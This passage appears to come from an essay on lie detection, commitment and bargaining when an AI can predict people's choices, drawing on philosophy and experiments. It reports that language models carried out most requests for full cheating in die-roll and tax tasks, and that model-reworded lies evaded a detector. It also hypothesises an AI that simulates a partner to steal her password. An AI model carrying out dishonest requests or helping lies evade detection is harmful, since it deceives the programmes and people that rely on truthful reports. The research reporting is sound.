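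People can also lie through a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When software reported for them, honesty depended on how explicitly they had to ask it to cheat. About 75% were honest if they had to write the exact rules, half if they chose example data to train the software, and 15% if they set a dial between accuracy and profit.

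When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, using AI models instead of human assistants increased cheating mainly because the models carried out more of the dishonest requests. In the die-roll task, people asked for no more cheating from AI models than from human assistants. In a tax task they asked for slightly more, telling AI models to declare 83% of their income on average and human assistants 85%. But the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out most requests for full cheating, while human assistants usually refused. An applicant who told an AI assistant only to "get me the grant" might therefore file a false report without composing a lie. A detector that looked for signs of lying in her own words would have little to examine.

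### Coaching, evasion and self-deception

Liars will adapt to a detector they know about. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector caught only 9% of lies after a language model had reworded them. Even if that detector never flagged a true report, the gap between its flag rates for lies and true reports would be only 0.09, and the aid programme would need a penalty of more than $11,000 to deter a $1,000 lie.

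An applicant could also mislead the AI without lying. Asked about her savings, she might say that her bank account is empty and leave out the money she keeps with her brother. Her statement is true, so a perfect lie detector would not flag it. Most research doesn't address this, since almost two thirds of the studies in the 2026 review dealt with invented stories. The programme could ask more precise questions or require full disclosure, but it would then reward a different kind of honesty.

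Sincere belief would be the hardest adaptation to detect. Christiano (2016) suggests in *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves* that a strong desire to look good and a limited ability to lie together explain many apparent biases in human thinking. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele found some support for this idea in an experiment reported in *Deception and self-deception* (2019). People became more confident that they had done well on a test when they knew they could earn money by convincing others of it.

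Suppose the applicant's grant depends on whether she supports her brother. She gives him money now and then, and over several months she comes to believe that he depends on her. Her report that she supports him is false, but she believes it, so the AI's chance of flagging it, t, falls to f, its chance of flagging a true report. No penalty can then deter the falsehood. Better lie detection would increase the pressure to form such beliefs. It could make people more honest, in that they say only what they believe, without making their reports more accurate.

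She can't just decide to believe something, and a false belief may hurt her elsewhere, for instance when she plans her budget. An AI that compared her report with her bank records could still discover the error. It would have to decide whether to treat a sincere mistake as a lie. If it did, people would have a reason to check their beliefs before reporting them, but it would also punish honest people for being wrong.

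### The law on lie detectors

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates lie detectors rather than banning them. It classifies polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk when they are intended for use by police or by migration, asylum and border authorities. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, state the systems' accuracy and design them for human oversight. An AI that helped a public authority decide who qualifies for essential benefits would be high-risk even without a lie detector. Human oversight protects people from being wrongly flagged as liars, but von Schenk's results suggest that it can also weaken the deterrent to lying.

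The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including lie detection. High-risk AI in regulated products has until August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, to infer people's emotions at work or in education. The ban would probably cover a lie detection system that detects nervousness in an employee's voice, but not one that analyzes only text.

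In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting lie detector tests, with exceptions for some security and pharmaceutical jobs and for certain investigations of theft. Government employers are exempt. The law covers voice stress analysers and similar devices used to assess honesty. Congress wrote it long before software could be used to assess the honesty of written statements, and it is unclear how far it applies to such software.

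## Whether people can keep to a policy after the prediction is made

A lie detector gives the applicant in the aid report example a reason to tell the truth while she fills in the form. If the AI relies only on its earlier forecast, she has to keep an earlier resolution when lying would gain her $1,000 and cost her nothing. According to functional decision theory (FDT), she should keep it, and according to causal decision theory (CDT), she should bind herself beforehand if she can. Neither recommendation helps her if people can't keep such resolutions or bind themselves.

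### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers someone $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and if she does, he will pay her in the morning. Once she has the money, she may change her mind and keep it without drinking the toxin.

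By the afternoon, she will either have the million or not, and drinking would only make her ill. She can foresee this, so she expects not to drink, and someone who expects not to drink doesn't intend to. She can't plan to form the intention now and drop it later, because that is a plan not to drink. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, or a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink.

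Kavka concludes that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. The million dollars gives the woman a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. Rudy-Hiller (2019) observes in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers of action usually agree that the puzzle reveals some limit on intentions, but disagree about what the limit is.

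If a human judge replaced the scanner, she could bluff. Wapner analyses a version with an imperfect lie detector and puts the accuracy of current methods at 70% to 80%. At 75% accuracy, someone who falsely claimed to intend to drink would win $250,000 on average, without risking a day's illness. At 99%, the same bluff would win only $10,000 on average. A superhuman predictor would therefore make Kavka's puzzle a practical problem, because pretending would rarely work.

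### The case for drinking

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) argues that drinking the toxin is rational. He begins with two farmers, one who needs help with his harvest next week and another who will need help a week later. The first would like to promise to return the favour, but he is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by keeping his word. If his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, only a sincere promise will get him any help. The first farmer can't make a sincere promise while he believes that breaking it afterwards would be rational.

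Gauthier assesses ways of deliberating instead of single acts. A way of deliberating is rational if people who use it can expect their lives to go best, counting the offers it allows them to make as well as the acts it recommends. Farmers who return favours get help with their harvests, and people who would drink the toxin get the million. Gauthier replies to anyone who thinks this mad that they would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a time-locked tube in their mouth to deliver the toxin, if nothing else would convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink would earn the same money without the night on the couch.

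He thinks people should keep a commitment only if they expect to end up better off by keeping it than if they had never made it. In the aid report example, suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the applicant learns that it has approved her. Honesty leaves her with $10,000, whereas without her commitment she could have expected only $2,000, so she should tell the truth. If she learns that it has refused her, honesty leaves her with nothing and she may lie. FDT gives the same advice in both cases.

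Gauthier argues that someone who would still weigh up lying when the time came couldn't sincerely commit to honesty now. To commit sincerely, she has to leave the lie out of her later deliberations altogether, not merely expect to decide against it.

The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with his theory of resolute choice. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans that she will still want to carry out, so she turns down the billionaire's offer. A "resolute" chooser adopts the plan with the best overall result and then treats the matter as settled. She is ill for a day and gains $1 million. McClennen sees this as cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves, which leaves both better off than if the later self reopened every decision.

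Resolute choice depends on a person still recognising her earlier plan as her own. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* points out that carrying out such a plan draws on more basic capacities for evaluation and memory. An applicant who resolved months ago to be honest, but no longer remembers why, may consider only the $1,000 she would gain by breaking her resolution.

### Plans that people don't reopen

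The philosopher Michael Bratman agrees with Kavka that a rational person wouldn't drink the toxin, though he thinks people often should stick to plans that have lost their appeal. *Strength of Will* (Holton, 2009) describes Bratman's test, which is that a person should stick to a plan if she would be glad at the end that she had kept it and would regret having dropped it. A dieter's plan to refuse dessert usually passes this test, but a plan to drink the toxin doesn't, because the drinker would have had the million anyway. Bratman calls this a case of "autonomous benefit", meaning that the reward comes from forming the intention and not from drinking the toxin (*Bratman on Intending*).

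An applicant who cares only about money also fails Bratman's test, since she would never regret gaining an extra $1,000, but one who would be ashamed of lying passes. Holton objects that regret is an unreliable guide. He describes Yuri, who loves two women and vows lifelong devotion to whichever he is with. Yuri clearly ought to choose one and stick to his choice. But if he is contented by nature he will regret neither choice, and if he is discontented he will regret both, so he fails the test either way.

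Holton's own answer depends on whether the person reconsiders. If the applicant reconsiders, concludes that she should lie and then tells the truth anyway, she is irrational. But it may be rational for her not to reconsider, even if doing so would have changed her mind. Holton gives the example of someone defending a ship, whose instruments place an attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc. He decides to fire missiles across the whole arc when the moment comes, so that he can attend to other threats. Recalculating would let him use a single missile, but he has good reason not to do it.

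Holton also asks how parents would bring up children in a world full of toxin offers. Parents already teach children not to reconsider what to do once they have made a promise, and he suggests that this may be a central moral skill. He thinks Newcomb's problem is different because nobody has committed to anything beforehand. He leaves open whether it would be irrational for people who had committed to a policy of one-boxing not to reconsider it.

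An applicant for aid will find it hard not to reconsider, because the form has a direct question about the fact she could lie about. Temptation can also change her beliefs as well as her desires. In the annotated *Bibliography* of his work, Holton describes evidence that it leads people to revise their beliefs, in ways that aren't always irrational. She might start to think that the programme is unfair, or that the AI has surely refused her already. On Holton's account, a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let such thoughts change the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. The objection seems right if the second intention is just another decision, so keeping the resolution may require something that is harder to undermine than a decision.

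### Giving up a dollar because of an AI's prediction

In four studies with 1,305 participants, Naito and Shirado tested how people choose once a supposed AI prediction is fixed. The versions with money followed Newcomb's rules, with a sure $1 in the first box and either $3 or nothing in the second. Other participants faced a random device instead of the AI, with the same payoffs.

| Study | No prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
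|---|---|---|---|
| 1: real money, 200 people | 26.0% | 41.0% | not tested |
| 2: real money, 601 people, no prior interaction | 15.3% | 45.0% | not tested |
| 2: real money, after interacting with the system | 15.3% | 42.0% | not tested |
| 3: imagined situations, 303 people | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

The percentages show the share of participants who took one box. In Study 1, participants saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor. In the interactive part of Study 2, a chatbot asked them about an expensive purchase and their attitude to luck. It was instructed to end by saying that it now knew what they would do. The conversation made no significant difference. People who knew more about AI were somewhat more likely to take one box, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the effect.

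Study 3 used three everyday versions of the problem. In the first, a company has already decided whether to hire a candidate, based on a prediction of whether she will interview elsewhere, and she then receives another invitation. In the second, a phone company has already chosen which customers will get a discount, based on who it expects to use little data, and a customer can claim a free data coupon. In the third, a platform has already given priority to freelancers it expects to apply only for a well-paid task, and a freelancer can apply for that task alone or for a badly paid one as well. Human experts influenced participants more than AI did. Some of those who resisted the AI wrote that they didn't trust it or preferred humans to make such decisions.

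The beliefs that participants reported in Study 2 make their choices harder to explain. By the formula for Newcomb's original problem, evidential decision theory (EDT) favors one-boxing at these stakes only if the predictor's accuracy is above 1/2 + $1/(2 × $3), or 0.667. On average, participants thought the AI would be right 62.1% of the time without the conversation and 62.9% with it. At 62.5%, one box is worth about $1.88 and both are worth about $2.13, so the average belief wouldn't justify one-boxing even under EDT.

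Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy varied, and someone who put it at 80% would have had an evidential reason to take one box. But one-boxers didn't have significantly more confidence in the AI than two-boxers did. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in "internal coherence", the degree to which people expect their actual choice to match the one they anticipate making. Someone who expects to act out of character at the last moment can't treat her choice as good evidence of what the AI predicted. This idea is relevant to whether people can keep to a policy, but the evidence for it is weak. Each participant chose only once, so the researchers couldn't measure each person's coherence. Their statistical model estimated that coherence was higher with an AI than with a random device, but with about a 17% chance that it was no higher.

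Some one-boxers were probably confused. A few said they expected the AI to predict a cautious choice, so they did the opposite and took only the second box. If they were right about the AI, that box was empty. Between 15% and 26% of people also gave up the dollar when the predictor was a random device, although doing so could not have gained them anything.

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half, the AI always predicted one box, and their rate of one-boxing held steady. For the rest, it always predicted both boxes, so anyone who took one box got nothing. One-boxing fell in this group, but 30.6% still took one box in the last round, twice the rate with a random device in Study 2. Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58%.

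The systems in these experiments made no real predictions. In Study 1 the program always predicted one box, so every one-boxer lost a dollar. Participants also had no earlier resolution to keep. The results do show that many people will give up a small sure gain when they think something may have foreseen their choice, even though they know the outcome is already fixed. An AI with a proven record might persuade more people to do this, but fewer might give up $1,000.

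### Promises that nobody enforces

Experiments on promises come closer to the applicant's situation, because people make a promise before they face the temptation to break it. In 2006 the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had one player decide whether to trust another. A trusted player could keep $14 and leave the first player with nothing, or take $10 and give the first player a five-in-six chance of $12. A first player who ended up with nothing couldn't tell whether the partner had chosen selfishly or the die roll had failed. Even so, 67% of the trusted players chose the generous option when they could send a message beforehand, compared with 44% when they couldn't. Many of the messages contained promises.

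Charness and Dufwenberg thought people kept their promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing someone's expectations. Christoph Vanberg tested this in 2008 by switching some partners after they had exchanged messages. The player with the final decision knew about the switch and could see what the new partner had been promised, but the new partner didn't know about the switch and expected just as much as before. People kept their own promises markedly more often than they honoured promises somebody else had made. They seemed to care about keeping their word, beyond any concern for what the other person expected.

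Vanberg's result matters here because an AI predictor may have no feelings to disappoint. If people keep promises mainly because they made them, asking the applicant to promise a true report could strengthen her resolution even if she thinks of the AI as a mere machine. Neither experiment tested promises to machines, though, and people are more willing to cheat machines, which suggests they would be less likely to keep such promises. A third of the trusted players in the 2006 experiment also kept the $14 even when they could send a message, so an AI would still have to work out who would keep their word.

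### Emotions and habits

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions keep people to their policies in the way philosophers say resolutions do. Someone who would feel $2,000 worth of guilt about a lie that gained her $1,000 doesn't need a theory of resolute choice to stay honest. The guilt arises when the temptation does, and she can't easily talk herself out of it. Frank also thought emotions are hard to fake, so other people can recognise someone who has them.

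Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993. Strangers talked in groups of three for about half an hour, then each played a prisoner's dilemma in private with the other two and predicted what each would do. Players cooperated in 73.7% of their choices. Their predictions of cooperation were right 80.7% of the time, and their predictions of betrayal were right 56.8% of the time.

These figures imply that players recognised about 89% of the cooperators but only 40% of the defectors. The two accuracies add up to 1.29, and in the aid report example honesty has the higher expected payoff when the sum is above 1.1. Strangers with half an hour to talk could therefore predict each other accurately enough, at least in a game they had just had a chance to discuss. Members of some groups could also promise each other to cooperate, which would have made their choices easier to predict.

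Habit may be more dependable than emotion when somebody is filling in a form alone. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasises that people often stick to a plan out of habit, without deciding to, and that the habit can be reasonable because of its overall results. This answers part of the objection to Holton, since a habit of not reconsidering doesn't need a further intention to support it. But Bratman limits the argument to avoid endorsing "rule-worship", which is following a rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. An applicant who has noticed that nobody will check her report is in that position, and her habit of honesty may no longer be enough.

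The psychologist George Ainslie described another way for people to hold themselves to a plan, the private side bet. *Resolutions and rational bootstrapping* (2009) applies it to the toxin puzzle, where outside incentives are forbidden and a person has to create extra reasons in her own mind. She stakes her future self-control on what she does now, believing that if she gives in this time she will always give in. Suppose the applicant expects to apply once a year for ten years. At an accuracy of 0.9, being known as honest is worth $7,000 a year to her. If she believes that one lie would make her a liar whom the AI could recognise, she is risking $63,000 over the next nine years for $1,000 today.

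The bet holds only while she believes that one lapse would lead to others. Holton asks whether such beliefs are accurate, since a lapse needn't have that effect. In her tenth year she also has nothing left to stake. Holton compares the reasoning to a 1984 experiment in which people kept their hands in cold water for longer if they thought this indicated a strong heart, though doing so did not strengthen their hearts. But he points out that someone who refuses a cigarette in order to see himself as a person who can refuse has still refused it. Similarly, an applicant who tells the truth to prove to herself that she is honest has still filed a true report.

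### Commitment devices

Outside Kavka's puzzle, people can use commitment devices, which are arrangements that penalize or prevent going back on a plan. In a study published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit unless they passed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers offered the account were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't. In 2006, Nava Ashraf, Karlan and Wesley Yin reported on a Philippine bank account that locked people's savings until a date or target they had chosen. About 28% accepted, and after a year savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among people offered the account than in a control group.

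These devices worked, but most people turned them down, including many who would presumably have benefited. The smokers' account also depended on a test, and nobody will ever find out whether the applicant's report was true, so she couldn't usefully stake a deposit on her honesty. She could instead give up the opportunity to lie, for example by having her bank send the figures straight to the programme. If she did so before the forecast, the AI could take the arrangement into account, and her choice would be rational under CDT. She would lose some privacy, which people who want to stay hard to predict would consider a serious drawback.

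### Resolutions that will fail

Kavka's billionaire pays people for intending to drink the toxin, so he would pay a woman who sincerely meant to drink it but lost her nerve in the afternoon. She would do best of all, because she would get the million without the illness. The aid programme, by contrast, pays people based on a forecast of what they will do. An AI that forecast well enough would refuse an applicant whose resolution was sincere but was going to fail.

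How much a weak resolution hurts her depends on whether the AI can predict when she will break it. Suppose she can apply every month and keeps her resolution except in the three months a year when she can't pay her rent.

| What the AI can foresee | Grants in a year | Gains from lying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| That she is usually honest | $120,000 | $3,000 | $123,000 |
| Which months she will lie in | $90,000 | $3,000 | $93,000 |

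If she were honest every month, she would get $120,000 from either AI. Her lapses therefore earn her an extra $3,000 if the AI knows only her general character, but cost her $27,000 if it can also see her bank account. When the AI predicts better, a resolution that someone usually keeps is worth much less than one they always keep.

Such an AI might also know better than she does whether her resolution will hold. She could be sincere in January and still be refused for March, because the AI had predicted that a rent increase would make her give in. A firmer resolution might not change that forecast. Setting aside a month's rent could, because it would remove the circumstances in which she gives in.

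## Who gains in bargaining when one side can predict the other

The AI in the aid report example follows a fixed rule, so an applicant who can keep to a policy of honesty benefits from its forecasts. In bargaining, an AI may instead predict what the other party will do and then do whatever serves it best. A person who knows that the AI will predict her choice can sometimes use this against it, even though the ability to predict her seems like a large advantage.

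### Chicken against a perfect predictor

Suppose a person and an AI play Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed toward each other and each must swerve or go straight. The table ranks the results for each driver from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the person's rank first.

| | AI swerves | AI goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Person swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Person goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the AI foresees that she will swerve, its best response is to go straight. If it foresees that she will go straight, its best response is to swerve, because backing down is better than crashing. She therefore chooses between a payoff of 2 for swerving and 4 for going straight, so she goes straight and the AI swerves.

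*Superior Beings* (Brams, 2007), a political scientist's book about games between people and an all-knowing being, describes a "paradox of omniscience", in which the ability to predict the other side puts the predictor at a disadvantage. The paradox arises only if the person knows that the other side can predict her. There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. The book's chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* explains that six of these games, including Chicken, produce the paradox. In all six, the person gets her best outcome and the predictor does not.

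In two further games, foresight hurts both sides. Suppose a person could share her data with an AI. Both would benefit if the AI used the data only as agreed, but the AI would benefit more by exploiting her. She knows this, so she shares nothing, and both end up worse off than if the AI could have kept to the agreement.

Brams's solution to the paradox is to change the rules so that players can keep making moves and countermoves after their first choices. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, which are those described by a single table of payoffs. The two positions are compatible because a game with further moves is a different game. An AI that has only one chance to act would still face the paradox.

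### How accurate the predictor must be

A real predictor would sometimes be wrong, and in Chicken a mistake could be fatal. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, give a general formula for the threshold accuracy. Let A and B be the person's payoffs from her two options when the AI predicts her correctly, and A′ and B′ her payoffs from the same options when it is wrong. If A is greater than B, and B′ is greater than A′, she should choose the first option when p is above:

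- (B′ − A′) / [(B′ − A′) + (A − B)]

The table applies this to Newcomb's problem, the aid report example, and a version of Chicken where each rank is worth $1,000 but a crash costs each side $100,000.

| Game and first option | A | A′ | B | B′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | 0.5005 |
| Aid report: tell the truth | $10,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $11,000 | 0.55 |
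| Chicken: go straight | $4,000 | −$100,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | 0.981 |

In this version of Chicken, an AI that always acts on its forecast can end up worse off by becoming more accurate. When its accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, the person goes straight instead of swerving, and the AI's expected payoff falls from $3,950 to $980.

Brams and Kilgour assume that people maximise their expected payoff given their choice, as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends. Causal decision theory (CDT) rejects this rule in Newcomb's problem, and its advice in Chicken depends on what the person expects to do. If she is confident that she will go straight, she expects the AI to swerve, so going straight is best. If she is confident that she will swerve, she expects the AI to go straight, so swerving is best. If she could commit before the AI makes its forecast, CDT would tell her to commit to going straight.

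### Games in which good prediction helps both sides

Brams and Kilgour also find that in eight of the 57 games with no outcome that is best for both players, a good enough predictor brings about cooperation that would otherwise be unstable. In these eight games, the cooperative outcome gives each side at least its second-best result, but the person would gain by abandoning it if the AI's choice stayed the same.

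In five of these games, no pair of choices is stable, because one side would always want to switch. If the ranks count as payoffs, the person should cooperate whenever the AI is right more than half the time. In the other three games, the person does better by not cooperating, whatever the AI does, and without prediction both sides end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For cooperation to be the person's better choice in these three, the AI must be right more than 75% of the time, again counting ranks as payoffs.

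The aid report example belongs with these three if the AI ranks funding an honest applicant first and refusing a liar above paying one. If it couldn't predict the applicant, she would lie, it would refuse her, and she would get only the $1,000. At 90% accuracy, she tells the truth and gets $9,000 on average, and the AI usually gets the result it ranks first.

Whether the AI's foresight deters bad behaviour depends on how the AI prefers to respond to that behaviour. The programme prefers to refuse a liar, so its foresight deters lying, whereas in Chicken the AI prefers to give way to a reckless driver, which rewards recklessness. If the AI prefers the same action whatever it foresees, as in the prisoner's dilemma, its forecasts give the person no reason to cooperate.

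Brams and Kilgour use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show how much the outcome depends on the predictor's preferences. Analysts often model the crisis as Chicken, in which the United States would rather tolerate Soviet missiles in Cuba than risk nuclear war. Under that model, if the Soviet Union had known that the Americans could predict its choice, it should have kept the missiles there. Brams and Kilgour argue that the Americans would have bombed the missiles rather than tolerate them, which makes the crisis one of the five games with no stable outcome. In that game, American foresight gives the Soviets a reason to withdraw. In support, they cite Robert Kennedy's statement that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, the Americans would. The crisis is weak evidence for their theory, since they chose the preference rankings long after the event, and they acknowledge that the Soviets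 were responding to a blockade they could already see.

### Being predictable as a way to commit

In Chicken, the AI's foresight makes the person's choice work like a commitment the AI can see. Game theorists call the player who commits first the Stackelberg leader, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives an example of what the leader can gain. The example also fits a freelancer who can rush her work or take care over it, and an AI that can offer her a small or large job. The table gives their payoffs in thousands of dollars, with hers first.

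| | Small job | Large job |
|---|---|---|
| She rushes | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| She takes care | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

She always gets $1,000 more by rushing than by taking care, so an AI that can't predict her expects her to rush and offers the small job. Each side gets $1,000. Promising to take care doesn't help, because the AI knows that she would gain by breaking the promise. If the AI can foresee that she will take care, it offers the large job and she gets $2,000. The AI still gets $1,000, so she gets the whole benefit of its foresight.

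She can do even better if the AI can foresee only how likely she is to take care. Suppose she uses a random device that tells her to take care 51% of the time. The AI still prefers to offer the large job, but it expects only $510, about half of what it got when it couldn't predict her at all, while she expects $2,490. If it could also foresee the device's result, it would offer the small job whenever she was going to rush. She would average $1,510, so she would do better to take care every time.

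### When the AI decides whether to check

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor always makes a forecast and always acts on it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a predictor that decides whether a forecast is worth paying for. In the paper's main example, a person pays to simulate an AI before trusting it with her savings. The mathematics is the same if the AI simulates the person.

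Suppose an AI can give a person $100,000 to invest. If she is honest, they evenly split a $50,000 profit. If she steals, she takes all $150,000 and the AI loses its $100,000. For $7,000, the AI can run a simulation that reveals exactly what she will do, and she can't tell whether it has run one. If she always stole, the AI would never trust her. If she were always honest, it would trust her without paying for the simulation, and then she would be tempted to steal.

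Let d be the chance that she steals. The AI's expected gains are:

- Trust her without checking: $25,000 − d × $125,000.
- Check first and trust her only if she will be honest: (1 − d) × $25,000 − $7,000.

These are equal when d is 7%. Let s be the chance that the AI checks. Honesty earns her $25,000, and theft earns her (1 − s) × $150,000, so the two are equal when s is 5/6. At these rates, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. The AI gains $16,250 on average and the person gains $25,000. Without the possibility of checking, they would have made no deal and gained nothing. They can still end up with no deal if the AI expects her to steal and she expects it to refuse.

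Cheaper prediction benefits only the AI in this game. If a check cost $1,000, the human would steal 1% of the time and the AI would gain $23,750 on average. The human would still gain $25,000, and the AI would still check five times out of six, because theft would be more profitable than honesty if it checked less often.

### Who gains depends on the game

Kovařík and colleagues prove that whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in one party, letting the other party simulate it can make both better off, provided the simulation takes few enough resources. In other games, simulation can help one side and hurt the other, or hurt both.

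| Game | Effect of the AI's foresight | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum games, such as matching pennies | The AI wins what the person loses | Only the AI |
| Trust games | The AI can safely trust an honest person | Both |
| Some commitment games | The person can lead and the AI must follow | Only the person |
| A shared business with a password | The person is afraid to take part | Neither |

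In the commitment game, one of the person's options gives her a higher payoff whatever the AI does. If the AI can't foresee her choice, she takes that option, and the AI's best response gives the AI 2 and her 1. If the AI can foresee her choice, she can switch to her other option, and the AI's best response then gives the AI 1 and her 2. The AI is therefore better off without this ability, even if using it were free.

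The password game is worse because both sides lose. An AI proposes a business that would earn it and a person 100 each. The person would keep her share in a password-protected account. An ordinary partner wouldn't try to guess the password, since a wrong guess means jail. But an AI that could simulate her choosing the password would get it right and take the money. She foresees this and turns down the business, so neither earns the 100. Her own honesty doesn't help, because the problem is that she can't trust the AI.

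Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard to determine whether simulation will help in an arbitrary game. They also describe a game where both sides do best if simulating the person reduces the AI's payoff, but not so much that the AI never does it. The person would refuse to play if the AI always simulated her, and the AI would refuse if it could never simulate her.

### When the person can act at random

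The $7,000 simulation reveals exactly what the person will do, even if she decides by tossing a coin. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the predictor learns how likely the other party is to be honest, but not how the coin will land.

Suppose an AI can lend a person $100,000. If she is honest, each side earns $20,000, and if she steals, she keeps the $100,000. The AI can pay $2,000 to check how likely she is to be honest. If it finds that she will be honest 99% of the time, it expects to gain, so it lends. But the AI breaks even when she is honest 83.3% of the time, so she can lower her honesty to 83.5% and still get the loan. The AI then expects to gain only $200 from lending, which doesn't cover the cost of the check. It foresees this and stops checking. Nothing then deters her from stealing,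 so the AI refuses to lend.

More generally, they prove that this kind of prediction can't make both sides better off if the person sees the AI's decision before she acts. Parfit's hitchhiker has this structure, since the traveller decides whether to pay after he knows that the driver has rescued him. If he could decide by a coin toss that the driver couldn't foresee, he could exploit even a driver who knew the exact odds.

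The AI does better if it can also make a restricted loan that she can't distinguish from the full one. Under the restricted loan, honesty earns each side $10,000, and theft transfers $25,000 to her. The AI prefers the full loan only if she is honest more than about 88% of the time. To get the full loan, she has to stay above that level, at which the AI already expects to gain almost $6,000 from lending. This is enough to pay for the check, so both sides can profit again.

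Randomness can also make cooperation possible. If the person in the password game picks her password with dice, an AI that knows only the odds can't steal her money, so she can safely go into business with it. A human would need real dice, since people randomise badly without them.

### When the AI can commit as well

All these results assume that the AI makes its best response to whatever it foresees. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) point out that this assumption excludes threats the AI would rather not carry out, and so limits where the results apply.

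An AI that could commit to going straight whatever it foresaw would win at Chicken, provided the person learned of this before making an irreversible commitment of her own. She would get 2 by swerving and 1 by going straight, so she would swerve. If she had already committed to going straight, they would crash.

The same contest arises in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $100 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models an AI proposer that predicts what the other player expects and offers the least she will accept. In experiments, people often refuse divisions they consider unfair, even though refusing costs them money.

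Suppose an AI proposes how to split $100 with a person who will refuse anything below $40. If the AI knows this, it offers her exactly $40, because keeping $60 is better than getting nothing. Someone who would accept $1 gets $1. Better prediction can cost the first person money even if her refusal is firm. If the AI knew only that her minimum was between $30 and $50, with every amount equally likely, its best offer would be $50, which is $10 more than it offers when it knows her exact minimum.

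She could gain more by being stricter. If she would really refuse anything below $99, this AI would offer her $99. But she must then be willing to turn down an actual offer of $98. CDT and EDT both recommend accepting any amount at that point, because refusing only makes her poorer. An AI that foresees this will offer her $1. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing low offers if the AI's offer depends on how she decides. Anger at an unfair offer may lead someone who has never studied decision theory to refuse it too.

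Now suppose that before meeting anyone, the AI commits to giving $10 to people it expects to accept $10 and nothing to everyone else. A person who would otherwise have held out for $40 now has to choose between $10 and nothing. If she lowers her minimum, the AI keeps $90 instead of $60.

The rule can also lose the AI money, because the AI gets nothing from people who hold out. If it bargains with 100 people who each used to insist on $40, it collects $6,000 by making its best response. The conditional offer collects more only if over two thirds of them give in. FDT recommends holding out here, just as it recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer, because the AI has less to gain from the threat if it expects people to resist. This works best when enough people resist. But an AI that could foresee each person's reaction could threaten only those who would give in and pay $40 to the rest. Holding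 out would then protect only the person who did it.

The AI also has to make its commitment believable, because she can't see whether it is bound by its rule, even though it can see whether she is determined to refuse. Soares's argument that people can't verify a superhuman AI's promises applies equally to its threats. Suppose a bluffing AI will offer $40 if it foresees that she won't back down. Giving in gets her $10. Holding out gets her $40 if the AI is bluffing and nothing if it isn't, so she should hold out unless she thinks it is more than 75% likely to be bound. An operator could reduce her doubt by publishing the AI's rule or its record of walking away from deals. Keeping a superhuman negotiator's workings secret might therefore weaken its bargaining position.

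### How AI bargains with people today

In experiments, AI already bargains about as well as trained people, and sometimes better. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 negotiated with students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. When they haggled over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains from the deal on average. The students were always the sellers, so some of its advantage may have come from being the buyer.

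In a second task, a job negotiation with several issues, both sides could gain by trading concessions. The students received extra coaching and got 53.8% of the gains, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

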